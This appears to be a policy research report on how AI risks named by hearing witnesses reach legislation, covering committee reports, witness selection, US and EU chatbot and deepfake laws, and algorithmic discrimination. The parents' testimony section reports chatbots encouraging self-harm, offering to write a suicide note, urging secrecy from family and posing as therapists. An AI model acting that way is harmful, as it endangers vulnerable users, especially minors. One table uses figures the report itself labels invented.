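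None of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, but 48 percent of the research documents did. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 16 percent of the reports and 57 percent of the research. (The study also gives the figure for reports as 13 percent at one point, but no whole number of reports out of 18 produces that percentage.) Dangerous capabilities appeared in 11 percent of the reports and 25 percent of the research. Discrimination appeared in 61 percent of the reports and 63 percent of the research, and inequality and worse jobs appeared slightly more often in the reports than in the research.

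Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that the committees gave too little emphasis to severe but unlikely scenarios. The word "unlikely" is debatable, since the Delphi experts estimated about a one-in-five chance of an AI-assisted weapons or cyber catastrophe within five years.

The comparison also favours the research literature. The 65 documents were included in the repository because they classify AI risks, so they list many of them. The committees had aims besides identifying risks. Eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a motive for the committee's work, and ten gave better government operations. The statistical test for individual risks is also lenient, with a threshold that could flag up to about one in five comparisons by chance.

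Chance is unlikely to explain why none of the 18 reports mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, though. If each report had independently had a 48 percent chance of mentioning it, the probability that all 18 would omit it is below 1 in 100,000. If the committees had just written shorter lists of risks, they should have mentioned discrimination less often too.

Migineishvili and colleagues coded the reports but not the presentations, so the count of zero for loss of control doesn't show whether anyone raised the risk. New Jersey's committee had 35 outside participants, 19 of them from industry. It may be that none of them mentioned loss of control, or that several did and the committee left it out of its report before anyone drafted a bill.

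A risk that a committee leaves out can still end up in statute by another route. California's 2023 report on generative AI is one of the 18 that did not mention AI pursuing its own goals. Two years later, the state enacted SB 53, which covers loss of control.

### The translation ratio

To measure under-translation, a researcher needs two shares for each risk:

**translation ratio = share of legislative documents that name the risk ÷ share of witness statements that name it**

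Hung and colleagues provide the first share for federal documents. To get the second, someone would have to apply the same 24 categories to what witnesses said and submitted in the hearing records. The table below combines the real document shares with invented testimony shares to show how much the comparison depends on the missing numbers.

| Risk | Share of federal documents (real) | Share of statements, case A (invented) | Ratio, case A | Share of statements, case B (invented) | Ratio, case B |
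|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 5.6% | 20% | 0.28 | 10% | 0.56 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16.4% | 30% | 0.55 | 30% | 0.55 |
| Unfair discrimination | 12.7% | 25% | 0.51 | 25% | 0.51 |

The federal documents are identical in cases A and B, but witnesses name AI pursuing its own goals half as often in case B. In case A, the ratio of this risk's appearances in federal documents to its mentions by witnesses is about half the ratio for weapons or discrimination. In case B, its ratio matches the one for weapons and is slightly higher than the one for discrimination.

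A single ratio is not very informative because it falls whenever the archive adds an unrelated entry, such as a hydrology fellowship. Comparing the ratios of two risks avoids this problem, since the new entry lowers both by the same proportion. The comparison would also cancel a scoring bias that inflated every count equally, but there is no evidence that Claude's errors are that evenly spread.

In the real counts, federal documents mention loss of control (AI pursuing its own goals) about a third as often as weapons and cyberattacks (38 against 112). It is therefore under-translated relative to weapons if witnesses name it more than about a third as often. For detailed treatment, the threshold is only about a fifth (10 against 48). In case B, witnesses name it exactly a third as often, so it is under-translated in detailed treatment but not in mentions.

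Filling in the missing column requires choices that affect the answer. Testimony from 2025 can't have shaped a bill from 2021, so the testimony counted should predate the bills it is compared with. Enacted laws and bills should have separate ratios, as should each step of the legal scale, or a risk that appears in dozens of failed bills will look as though it often became law. It also matters whether a witness spent an hour on a risk or mentioned it once in a list.

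AGORA leaves out general laws that don't specifically address AI, and gives the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as an example. A witness who warns about discriminatory hiring software may only want an agency to enforce that act. A low ratio for discrimination would then overstate how much was lost between testimony and statute. Fewer existing statutes cover loss of control, though tort law, which AGORA also excludes, might apply once someone has been hurt.

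## Who is invited to testify and which risks they name

The translation ratio is missing the share of witnesses who name each risk, and that share depends partly on whom a committee invites. A committee that invites three AI scientists will hear about different dangers than one that invites three union officials.

### How committees choose witnesses

In Congress, committee staff look for potential witnesses, majority members suggest names, and the chair makes the final choice. The minority usually gets its witnesses by asking for them, which the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* describes as an informal arrangement between the parties. The same report notes that some committees try to hear every reasonable point of view, while others invite only witnesses who share a single view.

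If informal bargaining fails, House rules let a majority of a committee's minority-party members demand at least one day with witnesses they choose, provided they ask before the hearing ends. The Senate has a similar rule for every committee except Appropriations, though the Congressional Research Service says senators seldom invoke it.

The majority can weaken the minority's right to call witnesses. In the House, the chair decides whether minority witnesses appear individually or as a panel, and the majority can schedule another day for more of its own witnesses, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Brookings' *The minority witness rule explained* (2019) adds that the chair has no firm deadline for scheduling the minority's day. The committee alone decides what is relevant, so the majority can also vote to adjourn if it thinks the minority's witnesses have strayed from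 the subject.

The invitation letter narrows the testimony further. According to the Congressional Research Service, it states the purpose of the hearing and which aspects of a bill or issue witnesses should address. It may also limit their speaking time. Staff often write the members' questions too. A witness invited to discuss cloned voices in elections can still bring up loss of control over AI, but if no member asks about it, the warning may be only one sentence in a written statement.

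Many of the staff doing this work know little about AI. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes aides who come for help with no more direction than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Whoever helps them can suggest both risks and witnesses before any hearing takes place.

### Who usually testifies

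Ban, Park and You, in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, assembled data on 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types by affiliation. Among witnesses with a known affiliation, 25 percent were federal officials, 9 percent came from corporations, 8 percent from think tanks and universities, and 2 percent from labour unions.

Ban and colleagues also examined which witnesses give Congress analytical information, meaning claims about a policy that someone could in principle prove false. They measured what proportion of each witness's words in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 came from a list associated with reasoning and information-seeking. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, while private citizens and representatives of religious organisations scored lowest.

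The gap is small, about 32 words in a typical testimony of 1,923. A word list also can't distinguish a sound argument from a bad one that uses the same vocabulary. A bereaved parent's account would probably score low, yet Ban and colleagues accept that personal testimony is politically useful because it helps members understand their constituents.

House committees invite relatively more officials, researchers and corporations to hearings without a bill. When they consider a specific bill, they invite more witnesses overall, from a wider range of groups, with larger shares from unions, trade associations and membership organisations. Ban and colleagues argue that this is because a chair who hasn't yet taken a position has a reason to learn about the subject, while a chair with a bill needs to know who will support or fight it. They infer these motives from the invitations, but the explanation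 is plausible.

The timing of invitations could put loss of control at a disadvantage. The people most likely to raise it are AI researchers and developers, whose best chance of being invited comes before anyone has written a bill. Once legislators are debating clauses, more of the invitations go to organisations whose members the bill would affect, and those organisations have their own risks to raise. No association represents people harmed by loss of control. Advocacy groups can partly make up for this, as the three sponsors of California's SB 53 did.

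Party politics also affects who testifies. When the president's party doesn't control the House, the share of federal officials among witnesses at legislative hearings falls by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rises by about two. In 1995, the new Republican majority closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on new technologies. Ban and colleagues also found that the two House committees that had relied on the office most then cut their share of research witnesses by at least 24 percent relative to other committees. Congress had cut committee staff at the same time, leaving fewer people to find outside experts who could fill the gap. Because the affected group included only two committees, other changes in those committees could also explain some of the drop.

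Academics make up a larger share of hearing witnesses when a subject is new, and think tanks and government agencies take a larger share as it matures, according to *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Dye's working paper on hearings from 1969 to 2021. The paper measures novelty by how much the language of a hearing's summary differs from that of earlier hearings on the same topic. Dye's explanation is that universities reward people for studying problems that politicians don't yet care about, while think tanks and agencies have to show that someone is using their work. If AI follows this pattern, academics will make up a smaller share of witnesses at later hearings, and the risks that mainly academics raise may come up less often.

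### The Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, the best-known of the early hearings after ChatGPT's release. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all 15 hours of testimony, classifying the witnesses by the interest they represented and then grouping passages into recurring themes.

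Leach says the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", but gives their number as 21 in one place and says industry supplied "ten of sixteen" in another. The appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes eight as purely technology industry, three as industry combined with academia or ethics research, and two as formerly industry. Industry's share is 38 percent if only the first group counts, 52 percent if the second is added, and 62 percent if all three are included.

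The highest figure includes William Saunders, who testified at a hearing called "Insiders' Perspectives". He is a former OpenAI employee who came to tell senators about the company, which makes him a poor representative of its interests. Even the eight pure industry witnesses came from different parts of the industry. Five worked for OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, NVIDIA and Microsoft, and three ran small companies that make or detect synthetic media.

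The hearings look more unusual when compared with Congress's normal practice. The table sorts Leach's 21 witnesses into Ban and colleagues' witness types, based on the affiliations in the appendix.

| Type of witness | All hearings, 1960–2018 | Six AI hearings |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25% | 0 of 21 |
| State and local government | 11% | 1 (5%) |
| Corporations | 9% | 9 (43%) |
| Think tanks and universities | 8% | 7 (33%) |
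| Trade associations | 6% | 2 (10%) |
| Labour unions | 2% | 0 |
| Former employees with no current affiliation listed | no such type | 2 (10%) |

Corporations had nearly five times their usual share of witnesses, and universities and think tanks had about four times theirs. That fits Dye's finding on new subjects and Ban and colleagues' finding on hearings without a bill. The absence of federal officials doesn't fit either finding. Some committees, such as House Armed Services, hear mostly from officials and raise the average for that group, but one would still expect a few among 21 witnesses. The absence of unions is less surprising, because at their usual rate they would have had at most one witness.

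### Three beliefs the senators shared

Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up.

One claim made at the hearings was that AI will bring enormous benefits. At the first hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems couldn't do this yet. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without Altman's qualification.

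The second claim is that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of NVIDIA told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image.

Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that carries American values, in competition with China. In the hearings it often came with a warning against heavy regulation. Rijul Gupta, who ran the company Deep Media, cautioned senators against copying China's state-driven approach.

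Leach's evidence that senators picked these ideas up from industry is uneven. Industry did use the cancer example before senators did. But Booker talked about the genie at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons, whom Leach quotes as taking up the nationalist theme from industry, also spoke at the first hearing, while Gupta appeared at the fifth. Altman and Christina Montgomery of IBM did speak about protecting innovation at the first hearing, so Coons could have been responding to them. More likely, politicians and executives were already using the same phrases. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff 2022), a dissertation finished before ChatGPT came out, found that policymakers paid attention to AI's ethical problems but partly absorbed them into concerns about innovation and geopolitical competition.

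### Did talk of the future crowd out present harms?

Leach argues that these speculative beliefs pushed aside harms that AI is already causing, including automated scams against older people and environmental damage that falls hardest on Black communities. The witness list partly supports this. No union or civil rights organisation testified, and Leach's appendix identifies no witness as a victim of an AI system.

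The transcripts may also support this claim, but Leach doesn't count how often each harm came up. Leach set out to find shared beliefs that drew on ideas of technological progress or on industry's view of the public interest. This search will find such beliefs if they are there, but it can't show how much time they took from other subjects. Two of the six hearings, with eight of the 21 witnesses, were about journalism and election deepfakes, which were already problems when the subcommittee took them up.

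At the second of these hearings, the prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also warned of a much darker possibility, losing control of advanced systems. Yet the category closest to loss of control came up in few of the federal documents that Hung and colleagues scored, which suggests that talk about the future did not simply displace talk about the present.

The belief that AI is inevitable may help explain this. Bengio and Russell had both signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. At the hearing where they testified, Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". But he and Senator Josh Hawley later introduced the 2025 bill that would require federal testing, so Leach goes too far in reading the remark as a refusal to consider slowing AI down or limiting the companies' power.

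A bigger obstacle to getting loss of control into statute is the "precision regulation" Montgomery asked Congress for, meaning rules for particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. Such rules can cover hiring software or political advertisements, but they fit loss of control badly because a model may evade its developer's control during training or testing, before anyone has put it to a particular use.

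### Stories and expert information

Committee chairs who want testimony that holds legislators' attention have to choose between inviting people with stories and people with data. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment relevant to this choice. In late 2021, working with a nonpartisan think tank, they emailed all of the roughly 7,300 U.S. state legislators. Each legislator received one of six randomly chosen messages with an invitation to a webinar on AI.

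Some messages told a story, such as the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error or the growing competition between the US and China. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message only described the organisation. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it.

Stories raised engagement by 30 percent relative to the control message, so if 10 in every 100 legislators had responded to the control message, about 13 would have responded to a story. Expert information did about as well as stories. Messages about ethics and social effects worked as well as messages about the economy and geopolitics, in both parties. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI were more likely to respond.

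Because the messages were randomly assigned, this is good evidence about attention, but it is weaker evidence about legislation, since clicking on a link doesn't commit a legislator to anything. A story may get a legislator to read about a problem without making them like the proposed solution. *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, a study of messages about early childcare policy, found that stories can even reduce state legislators' support for a proposal.

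The result is mildly encouraging for testimony about loss of control, since expert information held legislators' attention as well as stories did. But the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT was released, and the examples Schiff and Schiff describe are a real arrest and an existing rivalry between two countries. These examples don't show how legislators would respond to a scenario in which nobody has yet been hurt.

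### Labour first in New York

A New York hearing in January 2026 shows how much influence a chair can have through the order of the panels (Gonzalez, 2026, *Hearing Report*). Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the state Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, called the hearing to discuss the New York AI Act, a bill on the use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. The six panels were, in order, labour, industry, companies and institutions that use AI, academics and service providers, advocates, and community representatives.

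Gonzalez deliberately put labour first, explaining that the committee saw workers as essential partners in shaping the future of AI. The two witnesses, Mia McDonald of the Communications Workers of America and Odetty Tineo of the public employees' union DC 37, spoke for unions that together represented about 295,000 workers. They described call-centre software that scores an employee's tone of voice, and GPS systems that may flag a technician for stopping to use the bathroom. They also discussed jobs that employers hoped to leave to AI.

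Industry witnesses therefore testified after the legislators had heard those examples, and their panel lasted longest. They barely disputed that algorithms can discriminate, and mostly criticized the bill's methods: outside audits, advance notice to the people affected, and individuals' right to sue. Gonzalez answered with a list of documented cases, including an Amazon recruiting tool that screened out women. In the second round, Senator Michelle Hinchey asked about layoffs, a subject the industry witnesses hadn't chosen.

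Some questions were about what the bill should contain. Senator Nathalia Fernandez asked the labour panel which uses of AI the bill should require hospitals to disclose. McDonald named a proposal to replace "sitters", the staff who watch over patients, with AI systems. Researchers can look for specific requests like this one in later versions of the bill.

The witness list also fits Ban and colleagues' finding about hearings on a specific bill. Eight of the nine witnesses on the first three panels represented unions, trade associations or other membership organizations, and the ninth worked for Zillow, the property website. But the account comes from the chair's office and isn't neutral. For example, it notes which questions the industry witnesses failed to answer.

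Neither loss of control nor AI-assisted weapons appears in Gonzalez's summaries of the labour and industry panels. Gonzalez had invited these witnesses to discuss a bill about something else, so the omission doesn't show that they thought the risks unimportant.

The same problem affects any count of the risks witnesses name. If five of the 21 witnesses at the Senate's AI hearings had warned about loss of control, they would make up 24 percent of all the witnesses, but 38 percent of the 13 who testified at the four hearings that weren't about journalism or election deepfakes. With the same number of bills, using the second figure would make the gap between testimony and legislation on loss of control look considerably larger.

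## Harms with named victims: chatbots, children and sexual deepfakes

None of the 21 witnesses at the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings appeared as the victim of an AI system. In September 2025, three of the five witnesses before another Judiciary subcommittee, on crime and counterterrorism, were parents suing AI companies over their children's conversations with chatbots. Six weeks later its chair, Senator Josh Hawley, introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors, which has not become law. Teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them helped bring about a federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, in less than two years.

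### What the parents told the Senate

Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14, after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), Garcia told senators that the chatbots had engaged her son in sexual role play, posed as licensed psychotherapists, and never told him to talk to a human being when he confided suicidal thoughts.

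Matthew Raine's son Adam was 16 when he died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework. Raine said ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from letting his family discover his plans and had offered to write a suicide note. Senator Amy Klobuchar, citing Raine's written statement, pointed out that ChatGPT had also referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times.

A mother from Texas, testifying as Jane Doe, said her son had survived and was living in a residential treatment centre. She had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and he had no social media. Doe said Character.AI chatbots had introduced him to self-harm and had blamed his parents for it. When she sued, the company pushed the case into private arbitration under terms that capped its liability at $100.

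The parents testified under oath, but they were also plaintiffs, and nobody at the hearing disputed their accounts. Hawley had invited Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and representatives of other companies, but none came.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association argued that these cases were part of a wider problem. Common Sense Media had tested Meta's chatbot with accounts set up as teenagers. Even when the messages contained obvious references to suicide, the chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one conversation in five.

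Senator Katie Britt asked each witness to name one thing that AI companies or Congress should do. Torney answered, "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." Garcia also wanted to keep under-18s off chatbots, and wanted companies to release their research. Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said a chatbot should refuse to discuss some topics with any user. Doe wanted safeguards in place before a product went on sale.

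### From request to bill text

Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2025), or GUARD Act, on October 28. The Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's text the following April. The table compares both versions with California's SB 243, a companion chatbot law that the state legislature passed a few days before the Senate hearing.

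| Request | Witnesses | GUARD Act, October 2025 | GUARD Act, committee text | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No companions for under-18s | Garcia, Torney | Yes | Yes | No |
| Age checks | Garcia, Torney | For every chatbot | For companions only | No |
| Repeated reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Prinstein | Every 30 minutes | Only when a conversation starts | Every three hours, for known minors |
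| No posing as a licensed therapist | Prinstein | Yes | Yes | No |
| No encouragement of self-harm | Raine | Users of any age | Minors only | Safety protocol for users of any age |
| Safety testing before release | Doe, Garcia | No | No | No |
| A day in court for families | Doe | No | No | Yes |

Raine had told Britt that he wouldn't want a 20-year-old to be talked to the way his son was. The October draft would have protected a 20-year-old by making it a crime to offer a chatbot that "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, if the company knew of or recklessly disregarded the danger. The committee limited that crime to minors and changed the verbs to "solicits, induces, or coerces". A company could now argue that a chatbot that offered to write a suicide note had gone along with the user's plan but had not solicited or induced suicide.

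The committee's definition of an AI companion could help a family like the Raines, though. The October draft defined a companion as a chatbot "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. OpenAI could have argued that it designed ChatGPT as a general assistant. Under the committee's text, a chatbot can qualify through its behaviour, for instance if it simulates a sustained relationship and engages with a user's emotional disclosures. The definition matters more in this version because the age checks and the ban both depend on it.

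The fines rose at the same time, from $100,000 to $250,000 for each offence or violation. If a court counted each child as a separate violation, a company that let 1,000 minors use a companion could owe up to $250 million. The US attorney general would enforce the bill. State attorneys general could ask a court to stop a violation but couldn't collect the fines.

Families get no new right to sue, although Hawley closed the hearing by calling access to the courts "the reform we ought to start with". He said he had already introduced separate legislation to provide it, and Senator Richard Durbin was preparing his own, the AI LEAD Act.

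### A unanimous committee and no federal law

Parents watched as the committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office. At the end of June, the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

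Civil liberties and privacy groups have objected that some of the bill's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the bill restricts speech, adopts the worst features of age verification and leaves parents out of the decision. It also argues that companions can help some minors as tutors or coaches. The point about parents has some support in the hearing record, since Raine asked for parental controls and the bill contains none.

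Other federal bills take up different parts of the testimony. In August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package that would give parents "family accounts" to manage a child's use of chatbots (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). The House had passed its own child-safety package in June, 267 to 117, but without the duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). Senators introduced at least two more chatbot bills that summer, one from John Curtis and Adam Schiff and another from Andy Kim and Jon Husted.

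### California and New York

SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. They must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material for users they know are minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Garcia had campaigned for the bill in California, so state legislators had heard her story before she told it in Washington.

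In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill sponsored by Common Sense Media. AB 1064 would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. In September 2026 he signed a law requiring chatbot developers to assess risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. This law comes closer to Doe's request for outside certification, but the audits check whether developers comply with the law rather than approve products before release.

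New York's legislature passed its chatbot bill, S9051, unanimously in June 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28. The law bars companion chatbots from using twelve kinds of unsafe feature with minors, including pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and holding sexual conversations. LaCasse explains in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must offer more than one way to verify age, including one that doesn't rely on government identification. From January 1, 2027, the state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court could order a company to shut a chatbot down.

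In *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, Gioino (2026) quotes Hochul as saying there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped". Hochul named the same kind of harm the parents had described, but she was also running for re-election, and her remark doesn't show that the Senate testimony influenced the bill.

### Sexual deepfakes in US law

In October 2023 Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, learned that a classmate had used an AI tool to turn ordinary photographs of her into fake nudes and spread them on Snapchat. Students at a New Jersey high school did the same to Francesca Mani and other girls that month. Francesca's mother, Dorota Mani, testified to a House Oversight subcommittee in March 2024. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act that June. Later that month Cruz held a hearing on the bill in Dallas, where Berry testified.

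One hearing took place in the other chamber before the bill was public, and another took place afterward. Berry's family had also taken their case to Cruz's office. Cruz has said that Snapchat removed the pictures only after he intervened, many months after the family first complained. The family's contact with Cruz is at least as likely a source of the bill as any hearing testimony.

The law matches Berry's story closely. It applies to a "digital forgery", meaning an intimate image of an identifiable person that was made with software and that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from a real one. Knowingly publishing such an image without consent is a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison if it shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. Platforms must also remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, which addresses the complaint about Snapchat. They had until May 2026 to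 set up a removal process.

The law covers the classmate and Snapchat, but largely not the company that made the AI tool, because the crime is publishing or threatening to publish an image. Someone who generates a fake nude of an adult and keeps it private doesn't commit the new offence.

Requests for further protection continued after the law passed. In his September 2025 testimony, Prinstein asked Congress for legal protection against the unauthorised use of a person's likeness. The same hearing record includes *Written Testimony of Omny Miranda Martone* (2025), a statement from a victim of deepfake pornography. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a broader bill that would require platforms to remove unlicensed AI replicas of a person, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Klobuchar had mentioned a bill on that subject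 at the chatbot hearing, so this proposal also predates Prinstein's request.

### The European ban on "nudification" apps

The European Union moved to ban the tools themselves. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised pictures of real women, and in some cases children, from ordinary photographs. Two months earlier, the European Commission had proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act, mainly to simplify the law and delay some of its requirements. The proposal did not include a ban on such tools, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments added one during negotiations.

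The amendments took effect in July 2026, and the European Commission announced in December that the ban had begun to apply. The ban covers AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Because it falls under the AI Act's prohibited practices, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The order of events suggests that Grok prompted the ban, though campaigners and some members of Parliament already wanted action against these apps. A hearing like the Senate's does not seem to have been necessary. Legislators could see the harm on a public website and already had an open bill they could amend.

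All five measures reach step 4 on the earlier scale, a binding duty with a penalty, but they differ widely in their penalties and in how long they took.

| Measure | Penalty | Enforcer | Time from hearing to law | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, committee text | Up to $250,000 per offence or violation | US attorney general; states can seek court orders | Not law; 7.5 months to committee approval | Bill, last reported awaiting a Senate vote |
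| SB 243 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Injured people, by suing | About 6 months after state hearings | In force |
| New York S9051 | Up to $25,000 per violation | State attorney general | 13 months after the US Senate hearing | Signed; in force from January 1, 2027 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Up to 2 years in prison, or 3 if the victim is a minor; civil penalties for platforms | Federal prosecutors; FTC for platforms | 14 months after the House hearing, 11 after the one in Dallas | In force |
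| EU nudification ban | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | Mainly national authorities | No triggering hearing; about 11 months after the Grok episode | In force since December 2 |

### Causal stories

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that people turn a misfortune into a political problem by telling a story about who caused it. She sorted these stories by whether anyone acted on purpose and whether anyone intended the result. An earthquake is an accident, a crime is an intentional harm, and a careless decision causes harm inadvertently. The fourth kind, mechanical cause, covers machines and people that carry out somebody else's design. Political fights are often about moving a harm out of the accident category, where nobody is held responsible for it.

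At the chatbot hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn read out a Meta spokesman's dismissal of reports about sexual chats with minors as "not just fringe, it's hypothetical". Contradicting Meta, Hawley said companies designed chatbots to hold children's attention for profit and knew what would follow. Doe described her screen limits and parental controls, which made it harder to blame the parents. The GUARD Act's crimes require a company to know about the danger or recklessly disregard it, a standard between carelessness and intent.

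Assigning blame for a deepfake takes less argument, since the classmate who makes a fake nude usually means to humiliate someone. Stone also thought complex causes do poorly in politics because they offer no single culprit and no obvious place to intervene. Suicide usually has several causes, as a defendant will argue in court. That may be one reason deepfakes reached federal law first, but with only two harms to compare, other explanations are just as possible.

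It also helps when a similar offence already exists. Most states already punished people for sharing real intimate images without consent, so legislators could extend that offence to fake ones. Garcia made a similar comparison when she said that an adult who had sent her son the chatbot's messages would be in prison. The GUARD Act's definition of sexually explicit conduct comes from federal criminal law, and its rule against posing as a therapist resembles existing licensing laws. The bill had no such model for safety testing by an outside body, and neither version includes it.

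Doe described her son's injuries and asked for testing in the same statement, but testing was not among the remedies that made it into the text. Testing is the remedy most relevant to loss of control, which a developer would have to look for before anyone gets hurt.

### Focusing events, lawsuits and earlier drafts

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied in *After Disaster* (1997) how events such as earthquakes and oil spills push a problem up the political agenda. He defined a "focusing event" as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of worse harm to come. It affects a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

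The Grok episode fits this definition well, but the children's deaths don't, because they were private when they happened. Sewell Setzer died in early 2024, and his mother sued that autumn. Klobuchar mentioned another child, who died in 2023 and whose parents learned about the chatbot conversations only in 2025. The lawsuits did much to turn these deaths into public events.

All three parents who testified had already filed lawsuits, and another family sued Character.AI on the day of the hearing, according to IAPP's *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, says the hearing followed a spate of press reports. Hawley displayed a leaked Meta memo that permitted romantic conversations with children. Tech Policy Press' *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), published the day before the hearing,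 reported that the Federal Trade Commission had just opened an inquiry into seven chatbot providers. The lawsuits, the press reports, the memo or the inquiry could each have led to a bill without the hearing.

Some of the GUARD Act's content also predated the hearing. Common Sense Media had been calling for a ban on companions for minors since that spring. The October draft described a companion as something that "provides adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs", the same seven words that appear in California's SB 243. None of the witnesses used the phrase at the hearing, which suggests that it came from the California bill. The committee later removed the phrase.

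Some evidence suggests that the hearing mattered anyway. Senator Richard Blumenthal said there that chatbots demanded action "as a separate issue", but he was still deciding between adding provisions to the Kids Online Safety Act, his existing bill on social media, and "doing something separately". Six weeks later he was a cosponsor of the GUARD Act. Of the seven senators who attended, all but Klobuchar eventually sponsored or cosponsored it. They may have attended because they already cared about the subject, but Blumenthal's remark suggests that at least one of them hadn't settled on a separate bill.

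Senator Josh Hawley kept using the testimony after the hearing. Two days later, he cited the parents in letters demanding documents from five companies, according to his office's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). At the April markup, he shared more accounts from families in the room (Medill, 2026). Durbin said at the hearing that stories like these had once persuaded the committee's most conservative and most liberal members to vote together on child-safety bills.

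Such agreement was not enough to enact the Kids Online Safety Act, which also concerned named children and well-known products. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3, but Blumenthal said that large technology companies then blocked it in the House. The TAKE IT DOWN Act faced much less resistance from industry. Meta, Google and Snap supported it, as did First Lady Melania Trump. It requires platforms to remove particular images on request, whereas the Kids Online Safety Act would make them responsible for how they design their products, and the GUARD Act would make them turn away young users.

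## Discrimination and job loss: present harms that also stall

Legislation on present harms can stall, just as it can on speculative risks. In March 2023, two months before the first of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, witnesses described documented cases of discrimination by software to another Senate committee. Congress has still not passed a general law on the subject. Colorado passed one in 2024 but repealed its central duty before any company had to comply. Job loss has fared worse. None of the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues scored covers the devaluation of human work in detail.

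### What the Senate heard in March 2023

*Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023) concentrates on hiring. Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee about a screening tool that gave applicants higher scores if they were called Jared and had "lacrosse" on their résumé. In another case, a researcher answered an English-language video interview in German, and the software still rated her a 73 percent personality match for the job. On a larger scale, software used by Michigan's unemployment agency between 2013 and 2015 wrongly classified between 20,000 and 40,000 people's applications as fraudulent. The state garnished wages and drove some of the applicants into bankruptcy.

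The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian gave the committee a longer list of harms in *Hearing on AI* (2023). It included cameras that penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, a system that led the IRS to audit Black taxpayers more often, and algorithms that screen tenants and price mortgages. Venkatasubramanian also told senators that AI systems were not "about to bring about the downfall of humanity".

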